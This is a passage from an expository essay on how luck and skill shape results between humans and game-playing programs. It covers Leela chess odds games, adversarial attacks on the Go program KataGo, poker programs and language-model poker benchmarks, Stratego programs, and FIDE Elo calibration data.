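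In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games at queen-for-knight odds, where Leela starts without its queen and the human starts without a knight. With three minutes a player and no added time, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second a move. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 at blitz, won the prize several days later with a total score of 20 to 14. The next best score was 25 to 32, by Felix Xie, an International Master. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second a move helped a great deal.

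The next table gives the approximate FIDE rating a human needs for an even score. The queen-odds figures come from a post in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, and the others come from the reports on the Jerusalem event and the 2026 challenge.

| Leela's handicap | Human's time | Rating for an even score |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 min + 30 s | 2600 |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 2400 |
| Two knights | 90 min + 30 s | 2000 |
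| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 2900 |
| Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 2600 |
| Queen | 3 min + 2 s | 2350 |
| Queen | 1 min + 1 s | 2550 |
| Queen | 1 min | about Nakamura's level |

The estimates for slow games rest on few results. Leela played two games at knight odds in Jerusalem and five at two-knight odds. Three of those five were against players aged 12 or 13. The results alone would put the break-even rating closer to 1750 than to 2000.

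The rating value of a piece also seems to depend on the time available. In 2024 the Leela Chess Zero project estimated, mostly from faster online games, that each point of material changes Leela's performance by roughly 70 rating points. The estimates for slow games imply nearly three times as much, since giving up a second knight, worth 3 points, lowers the break-even rating from 2600 to 2000. The comparison is loose because the two figures use different rating scales, but people probably make better use of extra material when they have time to think.

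### Why extra time helps the human

At rook odds, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 against top grandmasters in blitz and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Leela moved quickly in both, so the difference of almost 600 points reflects how much better people play when they have longer to think. The usual estimate for ordinary chess is about 500 points. The difference may be larger at odds because the human starts with a winning position and only needs to keep it.

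As with the draw margin, a small change in the rate of mistakes can greatly change the chance of winning a long game. Suppose a player must make 70 moves to beat Leela, and a single serious mistake loses the win. Reducing the chance of such a mistake from 1% to 0.5% per move raises the chance of avoiding one all game from 49% to 70%. In real games, one mistake rarely erases a queen's advantage, and Leela usually wins after its opponent makes several smaller ones.

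Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected during the 2026 challenge that blitz games prove little because people make simple oversights when playing so fast. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, replied that a program's performance should be marked down by several hundred points for long games. He preferred blitz because titled players are reluctant to play longer games for small prizes, and because cheating is easier to hide when there is more time. The blitz scores are good evidence of how often strong players make mistakes under pressure, but they overstate the handicap that Leela could overcome against a careful opponent.

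### Who chooses to play

By December 2025 the Leela programs had played just over a million odds games on Lichess, about 698,000 of them at queen odds. A sample of that size leaves little room for luck, but the players chose their own handicaps and decided for themselves when to stop. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which sorts games at 14 handicaps by the human's rating and time limit, describes several ways in which this could favour Leela:

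- People who start to win consistently tend to stop or move to a smaller handicap, while those who keep losing often play on.
- Leela moves quickly, and many people copy its pace and play worse than they would against a human.
- The games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch, so people may resign positions that they would otherwise defend.

One user who played more than a thousand games also distorted the figures, producing a spike in the results for players rated 1400 to 1499. Many other groups had too few games for a firm conclusion. The post's author guessed that the estimated break-even ratings were a couple of hundred points too high.

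Practice improves a human player's results against a program that gives odds. One commenter, rated around 2470 at blitz, lost his first few games at queen odds but kept playing until his score passed 50%, after about 70 games. Xiong also had a losing record on the first day of his 2026 challenge, and said his earlier practice against the queen-odds program had helped him. A player who faces Leela for the first time is likely to do worse than one of the same rating who has learned how it plays. The Jerusalem event avoided much of this problem because each player had a fixed number of games.

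### Weak programs that beat a superhuman one at Go

Mcgowan has suggested improving Leela's search with a method that researchers used against KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, capture groups by surrounding them and compete to control more territory. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. The adversaries started level with KataGo and had no special moves.

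KataGo had learned by playing against itself, whereas each adversary played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When choosing a move, the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict what KataGo would play in any position, but it had no access to the network's internals. The researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

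The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means KataGo played its network's first choice without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

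The second adversary exploited a deeper weakness and took about 14% as much computing power to train as KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's network misjudges whether such a ring is safe. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Examining 10 million positions a move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary's own results stopped improving once it examined about 600 positions a move.

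Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned the method. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that handicap, a human professional would beat any opponent virtually every time. Other people have since beaten several top Go programs the same way.

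### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which an opponent was already carrying out the ring attack. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer win if KataGo searched even a little. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network when that network searched 4,096 positions a move.

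Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough repairs would last. They attacked later versions of KataGo, whose training included more of these positions, and tried two repairs of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the second, they replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different type, in case the original design caused the weakness.

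| Version attacked | New adversary's method | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Offered a needless capture | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the needless-capture method, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from recapturing.

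The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, another new adversary won 81% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. With a little search, each repaired version also beat the adversaries it had trained against nearly every time. But the training did not carry over well to new variants of the attack, even ones that looked trivially different to a human.

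### Why one rating cannot describe these results

The adversary that beats KataGo is bad at Go and loses to ordinary amateurs. Amateurs lose to professionals, and professionals lose to KataGo, so no ranking of the four by rating can predict all these results.

The adversary beats KataGo 97.3% of the time, which is odds of 36 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that KataGo beats a professional 99% of the time and the professional beats an amateur 99% of the time, which is odds of 99 to 1 in each case. The Elo formula multiplies odds along a chain, so it would put the adversary's odds of beating the amateur at 36 × 99 × 99, or about 350,000 to 1, but in fact the amateur usually wins.

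The circle is also a problem for the spinning-top hypothesis, if it means that very strong players rarely lose to weak ones with an awkward style. Wang and colleagues had expected results involving a program as strong as KataGo to follow the order of skill much more closely. The hypothesis could still hold for near-perfect players, because KataGo is not one of them. No human can beat it by playing normally, but its blunders show that it is far from perfect.

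In both Leela's odds games and the Go attacks, a good model of one opponent's mistakes helps more than better play in general. Leela needs that model to make up for a missing queen, and the Go adversary needs it to make up for its lack of skill. Ratings therefore predict results least reliably when the weaker side has been able to study the stronger one. KataGo was especially easy to study because the researchers could play it as often as they liked and the copy they played never learned from its defeats. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that kept learning during an attack might be harder to exploit. People can already learn during an attack, and even novices can quickly learn to defend against the ring attack once someone explains it.

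## Poker matches between programs and professionals

A superhuman poker program can easily finish a day's play behind, whereas a superhuman chess program beats an unaided human in almost every game. In poker, players are dealt random cards that their opponents can't see. Programs began to beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2016 and 2017, and it took tens of thousands of hands to prove that the programs were better.

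A hand begins with a forced bet from each player, the small blind from one and the big blind, which is twice as large, from the other. Each player gets two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up three shared cards, then a fourth, then a fifth, with a round of betting after each step. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the pot), call (match the bet) or raise by any amount up to all their chips. If nobody folds, both players show their cards, and the pot goes to whoever has the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the five shared ones. Testers usually reset both players' chips before each hand, often to 200 big blinds, so that earlier wins and losses don't carry over.

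Players measure results in big blinds won per 100 hands. Someone who folds every hand loses 75. Professionals consider a gain of 5 sizeable, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017).

### The arithmetic of luck

Let *m* be the better player's average gain per 100 hands and *s* the standard deviation of the result over 100 hands. As in a long chess match, the lead approximately follows a bell curve. After *k* blocks of 100 hands, its average is *mk* and its standard deviation is *s*√*k*, so

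chance of being ahead ≈ Φ(*m*√*k* / *s*)

where Φ(*x*) (phi) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its centre.

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports that the standard deviation of a single hand was about 26 chips, or 13 big blinds, in a million hands between two programs. Over 100 hands this grows by a factor of √100, to 130 big blinds, which is a more realistic value for *s* than the convenient round figure of 100. The table shows the chance that a player with an edge of 5 is ahead.

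| Hands played | *s* = 100 | *s* = 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 53% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 94% | 89% |

Playing 100,000 hands at 200 hands an hour takes 500 hours. In a single evening's session, the better player is therefore only slightly more likely than the weaker player to win, even with an edge that is large by professional standards.

In 2015, four professionals beat a program called Claudico by just over 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals regard that as a huge margin, but after 80,000 hands the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. With *s* at 130, the formula gives a standard error (the typical amount by which luck shifts the measured average) of 130/√800, or 4.6, so the margin was only about two standard errors from zero.

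### Removing luck from a match

One way to reduce the effect of luck is to deal every hand twice, with the cards and seats swapped. A player who held a pair of aces the first time plays against them the second time. Programs can do this because a fresh copy has no memory of the first deal. A person would remember it, so a test against humans needs two people, who play opposite sides of the same deal without communicating. Some luck remains because the two versions of a hand diverge as soon as someone acts differently.

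Burch and colleagues' AIVAT method corrects the score of each hand for luck. Suppose a program has bet its last 100 chips, its opponent has called, and the program wins with 80% of the possible final cards. On average it gains 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 chips. If a bad card comes, the program loses 100 chips and AIVAT adds 160. If a good card comes, it wins 100 and AIVAT subtracts 40, so the corrected result is 60 either way.

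AIVAT makes similar corrections for the program's own random choices, such as a bluff that happened to come at a bad moment. The opponent cannot see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were, so AIVAT also averages the result over all the hands the program might have played the same way.

Real hands require estimates of how much each situation is worth, and these may be poor. Burch and colleagues proved that the corrections still average zero, so a bad estimate removes less luck but does not favour either side. In their tests, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68%. Moravčík and colleagues, whose program DeepStack supplied better estimates, cut it by 85%. Because the number of hands needed depends on the square of *s*, these reductions mean far fewer hands are needed. The next table applies both reductions to an edge of 5 and an *s* of 130.

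| Reduction in *s* | Hands for a 95% chance of being ahead | Time at 200 hands an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 183,000 | 915 hours |
| 68% | 18,700 | 94 hours |
| 85% | 4,100 | 21 hours |

AIVAT needs the exact strategy of at least one player, including how often that player would have acted the same way with other cards. Only a program can provide this, so AIVAT does not help in a match between two humans. Researchers are still trying to remove more luck, for instance in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026).

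### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

At each turn, DeepStack calculates a strategy close to equilibrium for the current situation, rather than working out a complete plan before the game. It looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what follows. In November and December 2016 it played 33 professionals from 17 countries. The organisers asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks and offered prizes to the best three, but only 11 finished.

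Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, more than four standard errors above zero. AIVAT changed the estimate only slightly, to 48.6, but put it more than 20 standard errors above zero. It also made 3,000 hands enough to judge most individual players. DeepStack was significantly better than 10 of the 11 players who finished. It led the other by an estimated 7 big blinds per 100, which could have been luck.

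Brown and Sandholm (2017) pointed out that these professionals did not specialise in two-player poker. Their own program, Libratus, played four specialists over 20 days in January 2017. The four shared a prize pool of $200,000, most of which depended on how well each did against the program. After 120,000 hands Libratus led by $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. If neither side had an edge, a result this good would have a probability of about 0.0002.

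That probability implies a standard error of about 4 and an *s* of about 140, close to the figure from Burch and colleagues. If the hands were spread evenly, each professional played about 1,500 a day. With the edge it showed over the whole match, Libratus would lose to any given professional on about one day in three, and to all four combined on about one day in five.

The professionals had 20 days to look for weaknesses in Libratus, like those the Go adversaries found in KataGo. To guard against this, each night the program identified the bet sizes that its opponents had used most and that its plan covered worst, calculated good replies, and added them to the plan. It made almost no attempt to exploit the humans' habits.

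Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm introduced in 2019, plays six-player poker. An equilibrium strategy guarantees that a player won't lose on average in a two-player zero-sum game, but not in a six-player game, so Pluribus's strength had to be tested in actual play. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes two experiments. In the first, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the second, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus.

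| Program | Opponents | Hands | Program's gain per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 48.6 | under 2.5, with AIVAT |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 specialists | 120,000 | 14.7 | about 4 |
| Pluribus, 2019 (one copy) | 5 professionals at a time | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5, with AIVAT |
| Pluribus, 2019 (five copies) | 1 professional at a time | 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.5, with AIVAT |

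The Pluribus results have the weakest statistical support. For the first experiment, Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test of whether the program was better and found a p-value of 0.028. A two-tailed test, which also allows for the program being worse, would give about 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. In the second experiment, Elias's loss was statistically significant but Ferguson's was not.

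Winning a match also does not show that a program is hard to exploit. Moravčík and colleagues tested several earlier programs with a method that uses a program's probability of taking each action with each hand to search for the most profitable reply. It could win at least 402 big blinds per 100 hands from the 2016 version of Slumbot, a leading program of the time, which is far more than Slumbot would have lost by folding every hand. The same method lost more than 35 big blinds per 100 hands to DeepStack. However, it gives only a minimum for what a perfect opponent could win, so DeepStack may have weaknesses it missed.

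### Language models at the poker table

Since 2025, language models have played poker in public tournaments. In PokerBattle, nine models played no-limit hold'em for five days. OpenAI's o3 finished first, which TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* attributes to its consistency. The event lasted 3,799 hands, with a big blind of $20, according to tbreak's *openai o3 wins ai poker tournament*. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists profits of $36,691 for o3, $33,641 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $28,796 for Grok, or 48, 44 and 38 big blinds per 100 hands. With an *s* of 130, each rate has a standard error of about 21, so the order of the top three is little evidence of their relative skill.

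Smaller samples can produce odder rankings. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) reports results from 100 hands per model against Slumbot. Qwen3-4B, a very small model, gained 1.5 big blinds a hand, while GPT-5 lost 0.7. The difference over 100 hands is about 227 big blinds, with a standard error of about 184, so luck could easily explain it.

Other tests have used more hands or reduced the effect of luck on the results. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* had 17 models play 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, and *Poker Arena* ran 50 sessions of 1,000 hands with seven models. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), each model plays 5,000 hands against the same strong poker program, and AIVAT corrections remove some of the luck from the scores. *PokerSkill* (2026) uses that opponent to test models that consult a written library of poker advice, and reports that they can play at expert level. With GPT-5.5,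 a hand costs about $0.30 and 5,000 hands about $1,500. Without AIVAT, reaching the same precision could cost ten times as much.

The largest test is Kaggle's Game Arena. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a public poker tournament there, but the detailed rankings come from a separate contest in which every model played every other. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues report in *Game Arena* (2026) that ten models current in February 2026 played 900,000 hands, 20,000 for each pair. The researchers dealt every sequence of 100 hands twice, with the cards and seats swapped.

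| Test | Hands per model | Standard error per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| *Implicit Strategic Optimization* | 100 | 130 |
| PokerBattle | 3,799 | 21 |
| *GTO Wizard Benchmark* | 5,000 | 18, or about 6 with AIVAT |
| Vals AI | about 11,800 | 12 |
| *Poker Arena* | up to 50,000 | 6 |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | 180,000 | 2 to 6 |

The last row comes from the published intervals. The other rows assume an *s* of 130, which is only a rough guide, especially for tables with more than two players. The figure for Vals AI also assumes that the models played equally often.

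In Game Arena, the first and last places are clear but many of those between are not.

| Model | Gain per 100 hands | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | 30 | 22 to 38 |
| Grok 4 | 27 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 12 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 6 to 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10 | −18 to −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15 | −19 to −11 |
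| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19 | −27 to −10 |
| GPT-5 mini | −95 | −103 to −87 |

A model's average gain is a poor guide to who wins a particular match, because a model can win many matches by a little and lose the rest by a lot. GPT-5.2's gain was about nine times what professionals consider sizeable, but it won only 57% to 76% of its matches against each opponent. Grok 4 had the third-highest average gain because it took so much from the weakest models, though it won most of its matches against only three of the other nine. GPT-5 mini lost more than it would have by folding every hand, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked two places higher.

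Playing style also affects how much luck matters. Grok 4, which answered an opening raise with another raise 57% of the time, has the widest interval, while Gemini 3 Pro, which folded most often, has the narrowest. A weaker player can therefore improve the odds of winning one short session by playing for bigger pots, but may lose more in the long run.

The same models also played chess, where 40 games per pair were enough to separate them into clear groups. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and eighth at poker.

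### Luck of the cards and forced bluffing

Hidden cards help the weaker player in two ways. Together with the random deal, they add luck to every hand, which raises *s*. They also force good players to act partly at random, as Alice had to when she bluffed with a queen one time in three. This limits how much the stronger side can gain from a sound opponent, which keeps *m* low.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option with equal probability will break even on average against anyone, so even the most skilled opponent has no advantage. In poker, however, some mistakes lose chips even to an opponent who never adjusts, as professionals found against DeepStack and Libratus.

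A single session is hard to predict mainly because of luck. A player with an edge of 5 and an *s* of 130 has a 52% chance of being ahead after 200 hands. Doubling the edge raises this only to 54%. Removing 85% of the standard deviation, as DeepStack's version of AIVAT did, would raise it to 64%. Without that reduction, the edge would have to be about 33 to give the same chance. The limit on *m* matters more over a long match, where it determines how large the winning margin can be and whether there is an edge to detect.

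Random play also adds luck, so the two effects are not entirely separate. In tests by Burch and colleagues, correcting only for the cards dealt cut the standard deviation by 18%. Also averaging over one player's possible hidden hands brought the reduction to 39%. AIVAT, which also corrects for that player's random choices throughout the hand, reached 68%. The estimates of card values were crude, so these figures do not measure each cause exactly, but they suggest that badly timed bluffs and calls add a good deal of luck beyond that of the cards.

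### Stratego without dice or cards

Stratego has hidden information but no deal or dice, so all the uncertainty comes from what the players hide and how unpredictably they play. Each player arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board, and the opponent can see where each piece is but not what it is. When one piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see the two ranks, and the lower-ranked piece usually comes off the board. Capturing the opponent's Flag wins the game.

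*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ataraxos, a Stratego program that learned by playing against itself. Like a poker player, it varies its choices so that opponents can't easily predict them. In about two-thirds of its starting positions, it surrounds the Flag with Bombs, which most pieces cannot capture. If it always did this, opponents would know to look for the Flag behind Bombs.

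In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for each win or draw. Sokota and colleagues also built a version for Barrage, a faster and riskier form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. This version played four matches of 50 games each. In the first three, it played the moves its network chose, without looking ahead.

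| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Niemeijer | 15 | 4 | 1 | 85% |
| Stratego | Visitors to the 2025 world championship | 38 | 0 | 2 | 95% |
| Barrage, no search | Axel Hangg, ranked fourth | 29 | 4 | 17 | 62% |
| Barrage, no search | Sébastien Crot, ranked third | 36 | 2 | 12 | 74% |
| Barrage, no search | Niemeijer, ranked first | 26 | 3 | 21 | 55% |
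| Barrage, with search | Niemeijer | 31 | 5 | 14 | 67% |

Hidden information protects the weaker player somewhat. Sokota and colleagues say that competent players beat top players more often than they do in chess because good play requires so much randomness. Margins between the best humans are usually very small. Randomness can also narrow rating gaps, so two players score closer to each other than their results against a third player would predict.

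But the length of a game can matter more than the amount of hidden information. Stratego hides five times as many pieces as Barrage, yet Niemeijer did much worse at Stratego. Barrage games are shorter and depend more on a few gambles, whereas a long game gives the stronger side more chances to recover from a wrong guess. The comparison is imperfect, because the two programs may not be equally strong and the first match had only 20 games. Players also said that Ataraxos seemed "preternaturally lucky", with the right pieces always in the right places, but some of what looks like luck to the loser is skill, as in the parable of Mr. Humman.

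The results of an earlier Stratego program, DeepMind's DeepNash, show why the choice of opponents matters. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 games on a website, but Sokota and colleagues say that most strong players had already left the site. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked people it played.

Results are similar in Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that their program beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 (74%) and by 32 to 18 (64%). Over two months, it also finished first in all ten weekly two-player rankings.

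The program won 75% of its games against Niemeijer at Stratego and 62% at Barrage with search. By the formula above, Libratus had only about a 56% chance of leading a specialist after 200 hands of poker. When the gap in skill is wide enough, hidden information hardly helps the weaker player. Ataraxos won between 97 and 99 of its 100 games against each of five older Stratego programs.

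## How often the favourite wins in records of ordinary play

The poker and Stratego matches tested a few players under controlled conditions. Chess federations, poker sites and sports leagues keep records of millions of ordinary contests. With that many results, an analyst can collect every game in which a formula gave the favourite an expected score of, say, 76% and see what the favourites scored. The records are much less useful for explaining a particular upset, because they rarely show whether the favourite was ill, had an inflated rating or met someone who had improved since their last tournament. Players also choose which events to enter, so the pairings are not random.

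### The Elo curve in human chess

Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE on its ratings, has checked the Elo formula against the federation's records several times. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, used 1.54 million games, nearly all that FIDE rated between October 2007 and August 2010. Sonas (2020), in *What's Wrong With the Elo System?*, looked at games from 2017 to 2019. The chess journalist Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, published a smaller set of results from Sonas for elite grandmasters.

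| Period | Favourite's lead in rating points | Games | Elo formula | Favourites' actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2010 | 180 | 4,642 | 74% | about 70% |
| 2007–2010 | 240 | 3,180 | 80% | about 76% |
| 2007–2010 | 400 | 836 | 91% | 88.2% |
| 2007–2010 | 700 | 53 | 98% | 98.1% |
| 2017–2019 | about 500 (1900s against 1400s) | 22,150 | 95% | 86.6% |
| 2022–2023 | over 600 (2600–2799 against under 2000) | 199 | at least 97% | 96.5% |

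Favourites usually scored less than the formula predicted, but they still came close to a perfect score when the rating gap was large enough. In the 2007–2010 games, Sonas found that favourites with a lead of 700 to 900 points scored between 98% and 100%. Cauwet and colleagues had suggested that the weaker player might keep some minimum chance however large the gap, but if human chess has such a minimum, it is very small.

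The grandmasters in the last row dropped seven points in 199 games. They won between 93% and 96.5% of the games, depending on how many they drew.

### Why favourites fell short

Sonas came to believe that the curve has the right shape but that players' ratings are too far apart. In the 2007–2010 data, the formula fitted very well once he reduced every rating gap by a sixth. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) reports that the problem then got worse. Over the previous five years, players with a 200-point lead scored only 68%, which the formula predicts for a lead of about 130 points, instead of the expected 76%. Players rated 1000 and 2000 performed as if they were about 600 points apart.

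He mainly blames the formula that FIDE used for a player's first rating. It rated many weak newcomers, most of them young and improving, too low. They took points from established players, who became slightly underrated and then took points from their own opponents. Changing the prediction curve would not have solved this, because the ratings would have adjusted to the new curve and spread out again.

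In March 2024 FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000. A player rated 1000 went up to 1400, and one rated 1500 went up to 1700.

The pattern is different for chess engines. Berg examined nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900 and found that the higher-rated engine tended to score better than the formula predicted. This fits Sonas's explanation, since a given version of an engine does not improve between games as a child does. But it is not strong evidence, because engines differ from people in many other ways.

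### The 400-point rule

Under its 400-point rule, FIDE also treats any rating difference above 400 points as 400 when it updates ratings, so a favourite's expected score never exceeds 92%. FIDE introduced the limit, originally 350 points, to encourage grandmasters to play in open tournaments. With the usual *K* of 10, a grandmaster gains at least 0.8 points for every win, however weak the opponent.

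The rule may have contributed to the spread Sonas found. A reader of his 2011 article pointed out that strong players who score above 92% against much weaker opponents keep gaining points and so become overrated.

FIDE has changed the rule several times. Chess.com's *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* reports that players could benefit from it only once per tournament between January 2022 and February 2024, after which FIDE lifted the restriction. In September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's highest-rated players, gained nine rating points from 11 wins in two American tournaments, against opponents rated as low as 1800. Since 1 October 2025, FIDE has counted the full rating difference for players rated 2650 or higher, about 70 grandmasters. Nakamura then scored 5½ out of 6 at a Canadian tournament and lost 3.4 points, as Chess.com reported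 in *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025).

Sonas told Friedel that neither version of the rule matches what happens in such games. A top grandmaster playing 13 opponents rated below 2000 would typically score about 12½. The old rule set the expected score at about 12, so the grandmaster would gain five rating points. The new one sets it at 13 if the rating gaps are around 750 points, so the grandmaster would lose five. Sonas thought a limit of 500 or 600 points, with a maximum expected score of 96% or 98%, would be more realistic.

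### How often the favourite wins outright

Sonas's percentages are average scores, which combine wins and draws. Otto Milvang separated the two in a model for simulating tournaments, which FIDE published (*Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, 2024). He used 7.67 million games from January 2016 to April 2023, after adjusting the ratings below 2000 because they were too spread out. The next table combines his figures for favourites playing White and Black in games where the two players' ratings averaged about 2000.

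| Rating gap | Games | Favourite wins | Draw | Favourite loses | Favourite's score | Elo formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85,124 | 47% | 32% | 21% | 63% | 64% |
| 200 | 57,152 | 63% | 23% | 14% | 74% | 76% |
| 300 | 25,791 | 75% | 17% | 9% | 83% | 85% |
| 400 | 11,183 | 84% | 11% | 5% | 90% | 91% |

With the adjusted ratings, the Elo formula is never off by more than about two percentage points. This is not an independent test, because Milvang designed the adjustment to correct the mismatch. All the games in his data predate FIDE's 2024 correction, so they are no evidence of how well that correction worked. In these games, a favourite with a 100-point lead won less than half the time, while one with a 400-point lead won about five games in six.

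Milvang's data also show that draws become more common as playing strength rises, from 22% of games when the players' ratings averaged about 1800 to 40% when they averaged about 2400. *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games*, an article on Lichess, covers ten years of games between players rated at least 2500. Pairs of players rated about 2600 drew around 60% of their games, and pairs rated about 2750 drew 67%. By the article's estimate, a player rated 2600 with White against an opponent rated 2550 wins 36% of the time, draws 53% and loses 12%.

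The draw rate also depends on who has White. Draws become less common as the rating gap grows when the stronger player has White, but when the stronger player has Black, they stay about as common as between equally rated players until the gap reaches 100 points. This is probably because a weaker player with White who is content with a draw has a good chance of getting one.

### Persistence in online poker

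Poker players have no widely used rating to test, so researchers check whether past winners keep winning. In a game of pure chance, past winners would do no better than anyone else. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, bought records of 76.9 million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em from a company that collects them from a major poker site. The hands covered the year from October 2009 and involved more than 600,000 accounts, with an average of about six players per hand. The researchers added back the site's commission so that their findings would not depend on how much one operator charged.

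They ranked the 36,570 players with at least 1,000 hands in the first six months by their winnings. The ranking allowed for the number of hands and for how much each player's results varied, so a short lucky streak would not put someone at the top. In the next six months, 20,632 of these players were still active. Players from the top tenth stayed in the top tenth 21% of the time and dropped to the bottom tenth 5% of the time. Chance alone would make both figures 10%. As a group, the top tenth went on to win 6.2 big blinds per 100 hands, while the bottom tenth lost 3.9.

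An individual's past results explained only 2% to 5% of the variation in later results, depending on the measure. But when Potter van Loon and colleagues pooled the players into 100 groups by past performance, the groups' earlier results explained 67% to 80% of the variation between groups in later results. Each group played about two million hands on average in the first six months, so most of the luck cancelled out.

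To find out how many hands it takes for skill to show, the researchers compared the best 1% of players from the first half of the year with the worst 1%. They drew a set number of hands at random from each group's results in the second half and checked which group had won more. They repeated this 25,000 times for each number of hands they tested.

| Hands | Better group ahead |
|---|---|
| 10 | 53% |
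| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 96% |

They counted skill as outweighing chance once the better group was ahead more than 75% of the time. The better player would win 75% of contests if a coin toss settled half of them and skill settled the rest. The better group passed this level after 1,471 hands, or roughly 20 to 25 hours at one table. When the researchers compared the best and worst tenths instead, it took 6,512 hands.

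These numbers depend heavily on which players are compared. The best and worst 1% differed by 21 big blinds per 100 hands, about four times the edge that professionals consider sizeable. The number of hands needed is inversely proportional to the square of the edge, so an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands would need about 26,000 hands to reach 75%. However, the two groups' hands came mostly from separate tables, and Potter van Loon and colleagues expect that skill would show sooner if strong players faced weak ones directly.

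The 75% test also works in only one direction, because a result below 75% may mean that a game is too easy for extra skill to matter, rather than that luck dominates it. Bewersdorff's *Games of Chance vs. Games of Skill* describes a game in which two players draw lots for sides and then play out a chess ending with a king and rook against a lone king. The ending involves no luck, but any competent player can win it with the rook, so each player wins half the time.

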